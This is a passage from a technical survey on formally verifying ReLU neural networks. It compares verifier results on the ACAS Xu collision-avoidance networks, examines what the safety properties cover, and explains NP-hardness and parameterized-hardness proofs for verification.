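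The next advance was ReluVal, a 2018 program by Wang and colleagues. It bounds the network's output with symbolic intervals and halves the input ranges when the bounds are too loose. It starts with the input estimated to affect the output most, and it can check the resulting input regions in parallel. In their tests, choosing inputs this way cut the running time by up to 96% compared with halving them in a fixed order.

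ReluVal also found violations in all 40 questions known to have them. A widely used attack that follows the network's gradients found them in 24 when it started from 50 random inputs, and in only 6 when it started from 10.

A second program, Neurify, followed in the same year. As Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) describe in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, it adds linear relaxation to ReluVal's symbolic intervals and splits on neurons instead of inputs, starting with the neurons that most influence the output. They tested it on 178 questions about ACAS Xu, including some about five properties of their own. Neurify proved that the property held in 141 cases and found counterexamples in the other 37, all within its one-hour limit.

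The 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties on one network, for a total of 186 questions. Programs had up to 116 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new program called Vibecheck answered every question, and all found that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47.

The table below compares PyRAT's times with those of the other three programs, which come from the 2018 papers. PyRAT's results are listed by question number, without the names of the properties, so the comparison assumes that the numbers follow the order of the properties and networks. The totals fit that assumption.

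| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 5 days | 4.1 hours | 7.6 minutes | about 73 seconds |
| 3 | 42 | 9.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 10 minutes | about 51 seconds |
| 5 | 1 | 6.4 hours | 3.6 minutes | 21 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | 1 | 61 hours | 47 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | 1 | over 24 hours | 2.6 hours | 9.4 minutes | 1.8 seconds |

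Part of the gain comes from hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor and the 2018 programs did not use one. The competition's times also exclude the program's start-up time. On property 6, Neurify in 2018 was faster than PyRAT in 2026.

The best verifiers now answer these questions easily, but most of the proofs still require a search that splits the problem into smaller cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, tries to find an input that violates the property, then computes linear bounds without any splitting. It found 38 of the 47 violations but proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

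The 2026 competition also added two sets of 50 questions about ACAS Xu networks, written in a new specification format that can relate several networks or several runs of one network. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these sets, so their subjects are inferred here from their names. The "isomorphic" set presumably compares pairs of networks that should behave alike. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 questions, finding that 46 of the properties hold and 4 fail. The "monotonic" set presumably requires a score to move in one direction as an input grows. All 50 of these properties fail, and four programs found every violation. Whether that is a safety problem depends on which scores and inputs the questions involve.

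### What a violated property implies

Read the same way, the competition's table shows that property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex timed out. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 also hold. Property 7, which Reluplex could not prove or disprove in a day, is false. The network sometimes advises a strong turn even though the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds.

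Properties 3 and 4 hold on the 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested and fail on the three they left out. Those three cover cases where the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away. The failures may be harmless, because at the speeds and distances in these two properties, aircraft on steady courses would pass each other within ten seconds, long before they reached the same height. Clear of conflict could then be the right advice, even though the properties forbid it.

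The failures of property 2 are harder to excuse, because the published explanation does not cover five of them. Katz and colleagues tested the property on the 36 networks with a previous advisory other than clear of conflict, and reported 35 failures, which they judged acceptable. They explained that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. But the 2026 results indicate that the property also fails on five of the nine networks whose previous advisory was clear of conflict. In those networks, the bias should lower the score for clear of conflict, yet for some inputs that score is the highest. At the speeds in this property, the intruder is at least 44 seconds away even if the two aircraft fly straight at each other.

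In the counterexample to property 8, the network's advice differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

A reported violation can also be false. According to Wang and colleagues, two of Reluplex's counterexamples to property 2 came from rounding errors, and the networks do not violate the property. The 2026 results appear to confirm this for one of the two networks but list a violation for the other.

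ReluVal can also map the unsafe part of the admissible set by continuing to divide the inputs after it finds a violation. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed the angles and speeds and let the intruder's distance vary from 400 to 10,000 feet. The network was supposed to advise strong right. ReluVal proved that the network did so up to about 6,402 feet and found violations beyond that.

### How much the properties cover

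Property 7 allows the widest range of inputs: distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. It is the only property that covers this whole range, but it applies to one network and is false. By volume, property 1 covers about one part in 5,000 of the range, and property 3 about one part in 40 million. These fractions don't measure how often the covered situations occur, since dangerous encounters may cluster in small regions, but they show how little of the input space most of these theorems cover.

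Several of the requirements are also weak. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" but doesn't ensure that it is the lowest, so the network could satisfy the property and still advise a turn. Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" but allows any of the four turns, whether or not it would take the aircraft away from the intruder.

Property 3 also applies very late in an encounter. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the remaining 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by less than three degrees. Advising "clear of conflict" at that point would plainly be wrong, but forbidding it does little to prevent a collision. Under Property 4, the aircraft take between three and nine seconds to cover the remaining distance.

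None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Each concerns one advisory at one moment, while a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that searched for regions of inputs where following the ACAS X lookup table's advice could not lead to a collision.

None of the properties requires a network to agree with the table it replaces. That would be a natural requirement, and it would have covered the fault that property 8 exposed. But it would be much longer to write down, because it would need a condition for every region in which the table gives a different advisory.

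### Who chose the properties

Katz and colleagues name no outside source for the ten properties, so they seem to have chosen the properties themselves. They wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turning advice, no inconsistent advice within the regions where they raise an alert, and no strong advice when the loss of vertical separation is far off. Two of the five researchers, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped to develop the networks. They therefore knew the system well, but the list is not an independent statement of what a safe system must do.

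Later researchers mostly reused the list, which makes their running times comparable but doesn't make the requirements more complete. Copying can also introduce errors. In the 2017 definition of property 9, the intruder is ahead and slightly to the right, with θ between −0.4 and −0.14. Wang and colleagues' appendix for ReluVal gives a range from 0.7 to 3.14, which puts the intruder on the left. Property 10 has the same range, so this may be a mistake in the appendix rather than a change to the test. But if their program used the printed range, it proved a different property from the one defined in 2017.

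### The use in aviation certification

Katz and colleagues, who worked with the networks' designers, call the networks in these experiments an early prototype and say that development up to then had focused on the lookup table. Their proofs demonstrate the method on uncertified networks and are not evidence that an authority has approved such a network for flight. Wang and colleagues, however, describe ACAS Xu as a system of neural networks due for installation in more than 30,000 aircraft.

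In a certification case, a proof would replace testing only for the requirement it covers. The applicant would still have to show that the list of requirements is adequate, that the sensors supply correct inputs, and that the aircraft behaves safely when it follows the network's advice.

Collins Aerospace argues for such proofs in its contribution to the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. It says developers must use high-assurance design and verification methods to win approval for safety-critical functions based on machine learning. It considers checking a trained model's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that the model has no unintended functions. It cites a report on formal methods for "learning assurance" that it published with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in April 2023.

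The company's own benchmark uses networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing or a pump. Maintenance crews could use the estimate to schedule repairs, and pilots could use it to monitor the component in flight. Some of the requirements are robustness conditions, in which between 2 and 16 sensor readings may each change by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in a consistent direction when readings change. A third group, like the ACAS Xu properties, requires the estimate to stay within an expected range for all inputs in given ranges. In 2026, the requirement held in 45 of the 62 questions and failed in the other 17, and seven programs settled all 62.

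## Why is the exact question NP-hard?

The best verifiers now answer the standard questions about the aircraft networks in seconds, but every known exact method takes exponential time on some networks. Better programming is unlikely to remove this worst case, because a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

### NP, coNP and 3-SAT

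An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. In Sudoku, the example in Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), completing a grid can be painstaking, but checking a completed one takes seconds. coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has such a certificate.

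3-SAT is the standard example of a problem in NP. Its variables are each true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as X1 or not-X3. A clause joins three literals on different variables with "or", and a formula is a list of clauses. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. If so, the formula is satisfiable, and the assignment is the certificate. With n variables there are 2^n assignments to try.

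A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-hard, and it follows that 3-SAT is too. To prove that another problem is NP-hard, it is enough to find a polynomial-time method, called a reduction, for translating every 3-SAT formula into an instance of that problem. A proof that verification is NP-hard therefore translates formulas into networks, rather than networks into formulas.

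NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. The Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives one reason: a fast algorithm for satisfiability would also give fast algorithms for everything else in NP. The question was still open at the end of November 2026. After a series of AI proofs of related results, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

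### Turning a formula into a network

A simple reduction appears in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026). The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The value ℓ of a literal is x if the literal is the variable itself and 1 − x if it is the negation. Each clause gets four ReLUs in a single hidden layer:

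- three literal units, each computing ReLU(ℓ − 1/2) for one of the clause's literals, with output weight 2/3
- one overflow unit, computing ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three literal values, with output weight −1

For the clause "X1 or X2 or not-X3", the literal units are ReLU(x1 − 1/2), ReLU(x2 − 1/2) and ReLU(1/2 − x3), and the overflow unit simplifies to ReLU((x1 + x2 − x3)/3). If X1 is true and the other two variables are false, the literals X1 and not-X3 are true. The literal units then output 1/2, 0 and 1/2, which contribute 2/3 after weighting. Subtracting the overflow unit's output of 1/3 leaves a contribution of 1/3 from the clause.

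The same calculation covers every case in which the inputs are exactly 0 or 1:

| True literals in the clause | From the literal units | From the overflow unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The overflow unit makes every true clause contribute 1/3, however many of its literals are true. Without it, a clause with three true literals would contribute 1 and could make up for two false clauses elsewhere. The network's output is the sum over all clauses, so it is one third of the number of true clauses.

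Let m be the number of clauses and u the smallest number that any assignment leaves false. Soltanalian proves that, over the whole box of inputs,

maximum output = (m − u)/3.

If the formula is satisfiable, u is 0 and the maximum is m/3. Otherwise u is at least 1 and the maximum is at most (m − 1)/3. So a verifier that decides whether the output ever exceeds the midpoint, (m − 1/2)/3, also decides whether the formula is satisfiable. Writing down the network takes little longer than reading the formula, because the network has only 4m neurons and its weights and biases are simple fractions.

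### An example with eight clauses

Three variables allow eight clauses, one for each pattern of negations, from "X1 or X2 or X3" to "not-X1 or not-X2 or not-X3". Every assignment makes exactly one of them false. For example, when all three variables are false, only "X1 or X2 or X3" fails. The formula containing all eight clauses is therefore unsatisfiable, with u = 1, and its network's maximum output is 7/3, or about 2.33.

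If "X1 or X2 or X3" is replaced with a second copy of one of the other clauses, setting all three variables to false satisfies every clause, so the maximum rises to 8/3, or about 2.67. Each network has 32 ReLUs, and the two networks differ only in the four ReLUs for the replaced clause. With a limit of 2.5, as in the vehicle example, the original network is safe and the new one is unsafe.

Soltanalian also checked the identity numerically on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses. He found the fewest false clauses by trying every assignment, then separately maximised each network's output by mixed-integer programming. The two answers agreed up to rounding error.

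### Why fractional inputs don't break the argument

The table covers only inputs of 0 and 1, but the admissible set also contains every value in between, and an input of 0.5 is neither true nor false. If a fractional input could raise the first network's output above 2.5, the verifier would return "unsafe" even though the formula is unsatisfiable.

Write d for the distance from an input to the nearer of 0 and 1. A literal unit, after weighting, contributes exactly (ℓ − d)/3. If ℓ is above 1/2, then d = 1 − ℓ, and both expressions equal (2ℓ − 1)/3. If ℓ is 1/2 or less, then d = ℓ and both are zero. Adding up the three literal units and subtracting the overflow unit gives the contribution of a clause at any input:

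min(L, 1/3) − D/3,

where D is the sum of d over the clause's three inputs. The second term is a penalty for fractional values.

Rounding every input to 0 or 1, with 0.5 rounded up, never lowers this contribution. If the rounded assignment makes the clause true, the clause contributes 1/3 after rounding, which is the most the formula allows. If the rounded assignment makes the clause false, each literal's value before rounding equaled its distance d, so L = D/3. The clause then contributed min(D/3, 1/3) − D/3, which is never positive, and after rounding it contributes 0. So the maximum always occurs at an input of only zeros and ones. When all inputs are 0.5, for instance, every clause contributes −1/6, and the output of either eight-clause network is −4/3.

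The same formula shows where the earlier methods fail. A literal unit's pre-activation lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so its upper line in the triangle relaxation is ℓ/2, which contributes ℓ/3 after weighting. The exact contribution was (ℓ − d)/3, so the relaxation omits the penalty for fractional inputs. With every input at 0.5, each clause can then contribute 1/3, and the bound is m/3 whether or not the formula is satisfiable. For both example networks, this bound is 8/3 and the interval bound is 8.

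Branch and bound can restore the penalty. Splitting at x1 = 0.5 fixes the state of every literal unit that depends on x1, but for the first network it leaves the bound at 8/3 in both halves. Also splitting at x2 = 0.5 lowers the bound to 7/3 in all four quarters, which proves the network safe. The number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of variables, and a formula can have hundreds of variables.

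Estimating the maximum doesn't avoid the difficulty either. A random assignment makes each clause true with probability 7/8, so some assignment satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. The true maximum is therefore at least 7/8 of m/3, which means the relaxation's bound is at most one seventh too high. It is exactly one seventh too high in the first eight-clause network. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses, for any small ε > 0. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller percentage error than the relaxation on all networks of this kind. Soltanalian uses the same gap to show that random noise in the weights does not make verification easy.

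Other problems lead to even simpler networks. In the maximum-cut problem, one divides the points of a diagram into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Soltanalian notes that two ReLUs per line are enough, because

ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi) = |xi − xj|,

which is 1 if points i and j are in different groups and 0 if they are in the same one. The sum over all lines bends only upwards as any single input varies, so moving that input to one of its ends never lowers the larger of the two results. The maximum over the box is therefore the size of the best cut.

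### The first proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues published an NP-completeness proof in the appendix to *Reluplex* in 2017. (An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and also in NP itself.) They too translated 3-SAT into networks. Each clause computes

1 − ReLU(1 − ℓ1 − ℓ2 − ℓ3),

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. A final neuron adds up the clauses, and the question is whether the sum can equal their number.

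This works if every input is 0 or 1, but fails when inputs can be fractional. With all inputs at 0.5, the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, even in the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by adding, for each input x, a small network that computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a tiny number. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε and stated that this holds only when x is within ε of 0 or 1.

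Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that the result lies in that range for every x between 0 and 1, so the condition excludes nothing. At x = 0.5, for instance, both ReLUs are zero. They replaced the faulty part with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also corrected this error in an extended version of their paper, in a slightly different way.

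The other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP, had a gap too. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, since it can be checked by running the network on it. But they didn't explain why a counterexample, which is made of real numbers, should have few enough digits to write down and check in polynomial time.

Sälzer and Lange used a different certificate, a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these states are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), a longer version of their paper, shows that this also closes the original gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one that is short enough to write down, so an unsafe network always has a short counterexample. It also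 follows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

The 2017 claim was therefore correct, and Sälzer and Lange then strengthened it by proving that verification remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if every condition limits only a single input or output. For a formula with n variables, their network adds up |x − 1/2| over all inputs and subtracts ReLU(1 − ℓ1 − ℓ2 − ℓ3) for each clause with literals ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3. The sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1, and each false clause lowers the output. The output can therefore equal n/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

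The problem is NP-hard even for networks with simple weights. Sälzer and Lange showed this for networks whose weights and biases are all −c, 0 or d, where c and d can be any positive fractions. They argue, correctly, that practical networks easily meet such minimal requirements. Restricting networks to these weights therefore doesn't make verification easy in general, but individual networks with such weights may still be easy to verify.

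### Short counterexamples and long proofs

The question of whether a network has a counterexample is in NP, and asking whether the network is safe reverses the answers, which puts that question in coNP. A "no" answer to the safety question therefore has a short certificate, which is a counterexample. For the second eight-clause network, the certificate is the input (0, 0, 0), where the output is 8/3.

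A "safe" verdict also has a proof, such as the list of cases that branch and bound closed, with a bound for each. The first eight-clause network needed only four cases, but in general the list can be exponentially long. This raises the question of whether a better format would make every such proof short.

Unless NP equals coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety that a computer could check in polynomial time. Suppose every safe network had one. Then the network built from an unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that its output never exceeds the limit, which would also prove that no assignment satisfies the formula. Every problem in coNP translates into the question of whether a formula is unsatisfiable, so every "yes" answer in coNP would have a short certificate, and the two classes would be the same.

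Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ, although nobody has proved it. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply NP = coNP, but NP could equal coNP even if P and NP differ. If NP and coNP do differ, then in every proof format with a fast checker, some safe networks have only long proofs. This includes formats based on cutting planes and joint bounds, and any that nobody has invented yet.

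Many safe networks do have short proofs. If linear bounds prove a network safe without any splitting, the calculation is the proof, and repeating it takes polynomial time. But unless P equals NP, a verifier that relies only on such calculations must leave some safe networks unproved, because a verifier that proved every safe network this way would decide satisfiability in polynomial time.

### What hardness does not imply about trained networks

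NP-hardness describes how running time grows over an infinite family of problems. It does not apply to any single network, or even to the 45 aircraft networks together, because a program could store the answers to a finite list of questions. It also concerns the hardest networks of each size. Apart from special cases such as the annual competition's SAT-based benchmark, the networks people want to verify are trained on data, and the reduction gives no reason to think that training produces networks that encode 3-SAT formulas.

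In 2017, Katz and colleagues expected poor performance in the worst case but similarly noted that programs for solving satisfiability problems, which are also NP-hard, often do reasonably well in practice. Reluplex did too on the aircraft networks. Soltanalian also says that his theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and that it does not rule out fast methods for special kinds of network.

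The NP-hardness theorem doesn't establish whether trained networks are easy or hard to verify. Verifiers run out of time on many of them, and an engineer can't use the reduction to predict whether a particular network will take a second or a month.

Nor does NP-hardness mean that the time must grow as fast as 2^n. Many researchers used to assume something close to this for 3-SAT. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*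 (2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is a polynomial multiplied by

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C.

This grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c above zero, but it is still far from polynomial, and verification remains NP-hard. The saving is also small unless n is very large. With logarithms to base 2, the factor log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.84 for a trillion. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not directly speed up verification, since the reduction turns formulas into networks. Networks can also be translated into formulas, because the search for a counterexample is in NP, but the formula would have to represent all of the network's arithmetic and could have far more variables than the network has neurons.

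## Is the problem easier for small, shallow, narrow or noisy networks?

Verification might be easier for real controllers than for the networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, which have one input per variable and exactly chosen weights. Many real controllers have only a handful of inputs, and training never sets weights so neatly. Some restrictions like these make verification easy, but others that look just as helpful do not.

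### Few inputs

The four linear cases of the running example correspond to four regions of the input plane, with the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 as their boundaries. For one hidden layer of n neurons and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. Ten neurons and two inputs give at most 56 regions, although ten neurons have 1,024 combinations of on and off. For a fixed number of inputs, the count grows like n^d instead of 2^n.

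Each additional hidden layer cuts the existing regions again, so a network with l layers, including the output layer, has at most about n^((l−1)d) regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and solves a linear program in each. Its running time is n^((l−1)d) times a polynomial in the length of the network's description.

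In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) had already proved a polynomial bound for two kinds of network with a fixed number of inputs. The first kind has one hidden layer, and their algorithm enumerates its regions in the same way. The second, the two-level lattice network, computes several linear functions, takes the minimum of each of several groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. The order of the linear functions' values determines which one is the output. That order changes only where two of the functions are equal, so N linear functions give at most N(N−1)/2 boundaries to consider, however many groups there are.

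This is consistent with NP-hardness, because both bounds are exponential in the number of inputs, and the 3-SAT networks need an input for every variable. Ferlez and Shoukry also warn that a lattice network can need exponentially more neurons than a deep network computing the same function. A bound polynomial in the lattice network's size may therefore not help someone who starts with the deep network.

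Enumerating the regions can be infeasible even with few inputs. The aircraft networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the crude count is 50^30, or about 10^51 regions. The sharper formula gives a limit of about 2.4 million regions per layer, or about 2 × 10^38 for six layers. Yet PyRAT resolved all 45 questions about property 1 in little more than a minute. A verifier with good bounds never lists the regions, because one bound can settle a box containing a huge number of them.

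### Does the exponent have to grow with the number of inputs?

For a network with n neurons and d inputs, a running time of n^d is polynomial for every fixed d, but each additional input multiplies it by n. A running time like 2^d · n² would be far better, taking about a billion steps for 1,000 neurons and 10 inputs, compared with 10^30 for n^d. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in at most f(d) · N^c steps, where N is the length of the problem's description, f can be any function, and c is a constant that does not depend on d.

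Finding a clique, a group of k points in a diagram that are all connected to one another, is the standard example of a problem that seems to have no fixed-parameter algorithm. Trying every group takes about n^k steps for n points. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for clique and for every other problem in a large class named W[1]. Most complexity theorists believe that no W[1]-hard problem has such an algorithm.

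Froese and colleagues prove that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even for networks with one hidden layer. They start from a version of the clique problem in which every point has one of k colours and the clique must contain one point of each colour. The network has one input for each colour, and its value selects a point of that colour.

Suppose that there are two red points, numbered 1 and 2, and two blue points, numbered 4 and 8, and that the only connection is between 2 and 4. The network adds up three kinds of spike, each built from three ReLUs like the one in Section 1:

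- for the red input x, a spike of height 1 at 1 and at 2
- for the blue input y, a spike of height 1 at 4 and at 8
- for the connection, a spike of height 1 wherever x + y = 6

At x = 2 and y = 4 the output is 3, the highest possible value. At x = 1 and y = 4 it is only 2, because the sum is 5. The construction works because no two pairs of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same sum. If the points were numbered 1 to 4, the sum 5 could come from either 1 and 4 or 2 and 3, and those two connections would be indistinguishable.

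The argument also holds for inputs that fall between the numbers. Point spikes reach only 1/8 to either side and connection spikes only 1/4, and if two inputs are each within 1/8 of their points, their sum is within 1/4 of the points' sum. For k colours, the maximum output is k + k(k−1)/2 if the clique exists. Otherwise at least one term is always zero, and the maximum is at least 1 lower.

Since the network has only k inputs, a fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would also find cliques. Adding layers makes the problem hard for higher levels of the same hierarchy of classes. The neurons in the one-layer construction have only one or two incoming connections and modest weights, so requiring sparse connections and small weights does not make the problem easier either.

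Froese and colleagues proved a stronger bound by assuming the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture about 3-SAT from the last section. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can find cliques in f(k) · n^(o(k)) steps, where o(k) stands for anything that grows more slowly than k. By the reduction, the exponent in the running time of verification would then have to grow in proportion to d, and listing the regions would be essentially the best possible method.

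That conclusion has lost its support, because the hypothesis turned out to be false a month after the revised paper appeared on 3 September 2026. The proof that verification is as hard as clique still stands, and so does the W[1]-hardness, because disproving the hypothesis does not provide a fixed-parameter algorithm for clique. But a verification algorithm whose exponent grows like the square root of d, for example, is no longer ruled out. Nobody has derived one from the new 3-SAT algorithms, so region enumeration may still be close to optimal.

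### A single input, or a narrow network

Verification is easy for a network with one input and one hidden layer of n neurons, because the function has at most n + 1 straight pieces and checking the ends of each is enough. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard again if depth is unlimited, even with one input.

Their network splits a single input number into its digits. Suppose the input is 472. The first hidden layer counts how many times 100 fits into it, which gives 4. The network subtracts 400, and the next layer finds the 7 in the same way. After k such layers, the network has k digits, which the rest of the network treats as k inputs. A ReLU network is continuous, so its counting steps are steep ramps instead of jumps, and some inputs produce fractional digits. This does not matter, because the rest of the network never gives a positive output for an unsatisfiable formula,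 whatever numbers it receives.

Having few inputs therefore helps only if the depth is also limited. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that verification is NP-complete for networks with at most four neurons per layer, so limiting the width alone is not enough.

### Approximate answers

Froese and colleagues prove that estimating a network's maximum output to within any guaranteed factor is NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. This includes loose estimates that a designer might accept, such as one within a factor of ten.

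The proof only needs to change the last bias. In the clique network with ten colours, the maximum output is 55 if the clique exists and at most 54 if it doesn't. Since 55 and 54 differ by less than 2%, an estimate within a factor of ten could not distinguish them. Subtracting 54 from the output makes the maximum 1 if the clique exists and at most 0 if it doesn't. An estimate correct to within any factor, however large, is then enough to tell whether the maximum is positive.

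The result comes partly from measuring error as a ratio, which becomes meaningless near zero. But the limit in a safety property can be anywhere, so a verifier has to work near zero once it subtracts the limit from the output. The same network also shows that guaranteeing an absolute error below 1/2 is hard. Fast methods such as linear relaxation still give valid bounds, but unless P equals NP, they can't guarantee that the bound is close to the true maximum on every network.

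The Lipschitz constant is no easier to estimate. If we pass the output of the modified clique network through another ReLU, the result is zero everywhere when no clique exists, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. When a clique exists, the output rises to 1 somewhere, so the constant is positive. An estimate within any factor of the true constant would therefore reveal whether a clique exists. So unless P equals NP, every fast upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, including those from Section 2, overestimates it by an arbitrarily large factor on some networks with two hidden layers.

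For networks with one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues extend the NP-hardness of exact computation mentioned in Section 2 from ordinary distance to a family of distance measures. An extra layer matters a lot when checking whether a network is zero everywhere, which takes polynomial time with one hidden layer but is NP-hard with two.

### Random noise in the weights

The hard networks depend on carefully matched weights, so a small random change to every weight might remove the difficulty. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs can take exponential time on specially built problems, but its expected time becomes polynomial when random noise is added to the numbers. Smoothed analysis is the study of this setting, in which an adversary picks the problem and random noise then perturbs it.

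Soltanalian proves that adding noise to a network's coefficients does not make exact verification easy. He adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias of a network whose coefficients lie between −1 and 1, then rounds the results to finitely many digits. If a sound and complete verifier ran in polynomial expected time on the noisy version of every such network, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with only a small chance of error. Most computer scientists consider that about as unlikely as P = NP.

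For the networks from the last section, the maximum output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. Håstad's theorem makes it NP-hard to tell formulas in which all clauses can be true at once from those in which at most 90% can. The proof compares the maximum outputs for these two kinds of formula, which both grow with the number of clauses m. With 6,000 clauses, the maximum is 2,000 for the first kind and at most 1,800 for the second, so a limit of 1,900 is at least 100 away from both.

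Changing one coefficient by t moves the output by at most 2t anywhere in the input box, and for many coefficients by less, so changing every coefficient by t moves it by at most 23m · t. The average size of the noise is about 0.0004, so with m = 6,000 clauses the noise moves the output by at most about 54 on average, well inside the margin of 100. The total effect comes from many independent noise terms, so it rarely strays far from its average, and Soltanalian shows that the noise changes the verdict with probability at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore almost always give the right answer for the original formula.

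This argument depends on the 90% gap. If only one clause of each unsatisfiable formula had to be false, the margin would be 1/6 for every m, and the noise would exceed it once the network was large enough. Soltanalian tested this by combining copies of the eight-clause networks and finding the noise level at which the argument still guaranteed an unchanged verdict in half the trials. When every copy contributed to the margin, that level stayed at about 0.0011 as the number of copies rose from 1 to 128. When only one copy contributed, it fell to about 0.0000085 over the same range.

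The theorem shows that verification can be hard even without exact coincidences among the weights. However, it concerns networks that an adversary chose before noise was added, and noise may still help a particular verifier on a particular network.

### Smooth activation functions

For ReLU networks, checking every case eventually gives an answer. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can always give an exact answer for networks with smooth activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, even with unlimited time.

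The obstacle is an unsolved problem about the exponential function, from which the sigmoid and tanh are built. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide the truth of any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. It has been an open question since the 1950s whether an algorithm can still do this when the statements may also contain the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that such an algorithm exists if and only if there is one for exact verification of networks that can combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU. In November 2026, Bournez and colleagues still described the decidability of such problems as resting on contested hypotheses.

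The difficulty comes from outputs that touch the unsafe region or miss it by an extremely small distance, and it disappears if the verifier may be slightly imprecise. Bournez and colleagues choose a tolerance δ and require the verifier to answer "yes" if some admissible input produces an output within δ of the unsafe region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. They prove that this version is NP-complete for tanh, the sigmoid and most other common activation functions, including GELU, even if no layer has more than six neurons.

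With a tolerance, verifying smooth networks is in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks. A designer loses little by accepting a tolerance, since a safety margin of less than a billionth of a unit is hardly useful in practice. When the bounds from a method such as CROWN do not overlap the unsafe region, the proof is complete without an answer to Tarski's question.

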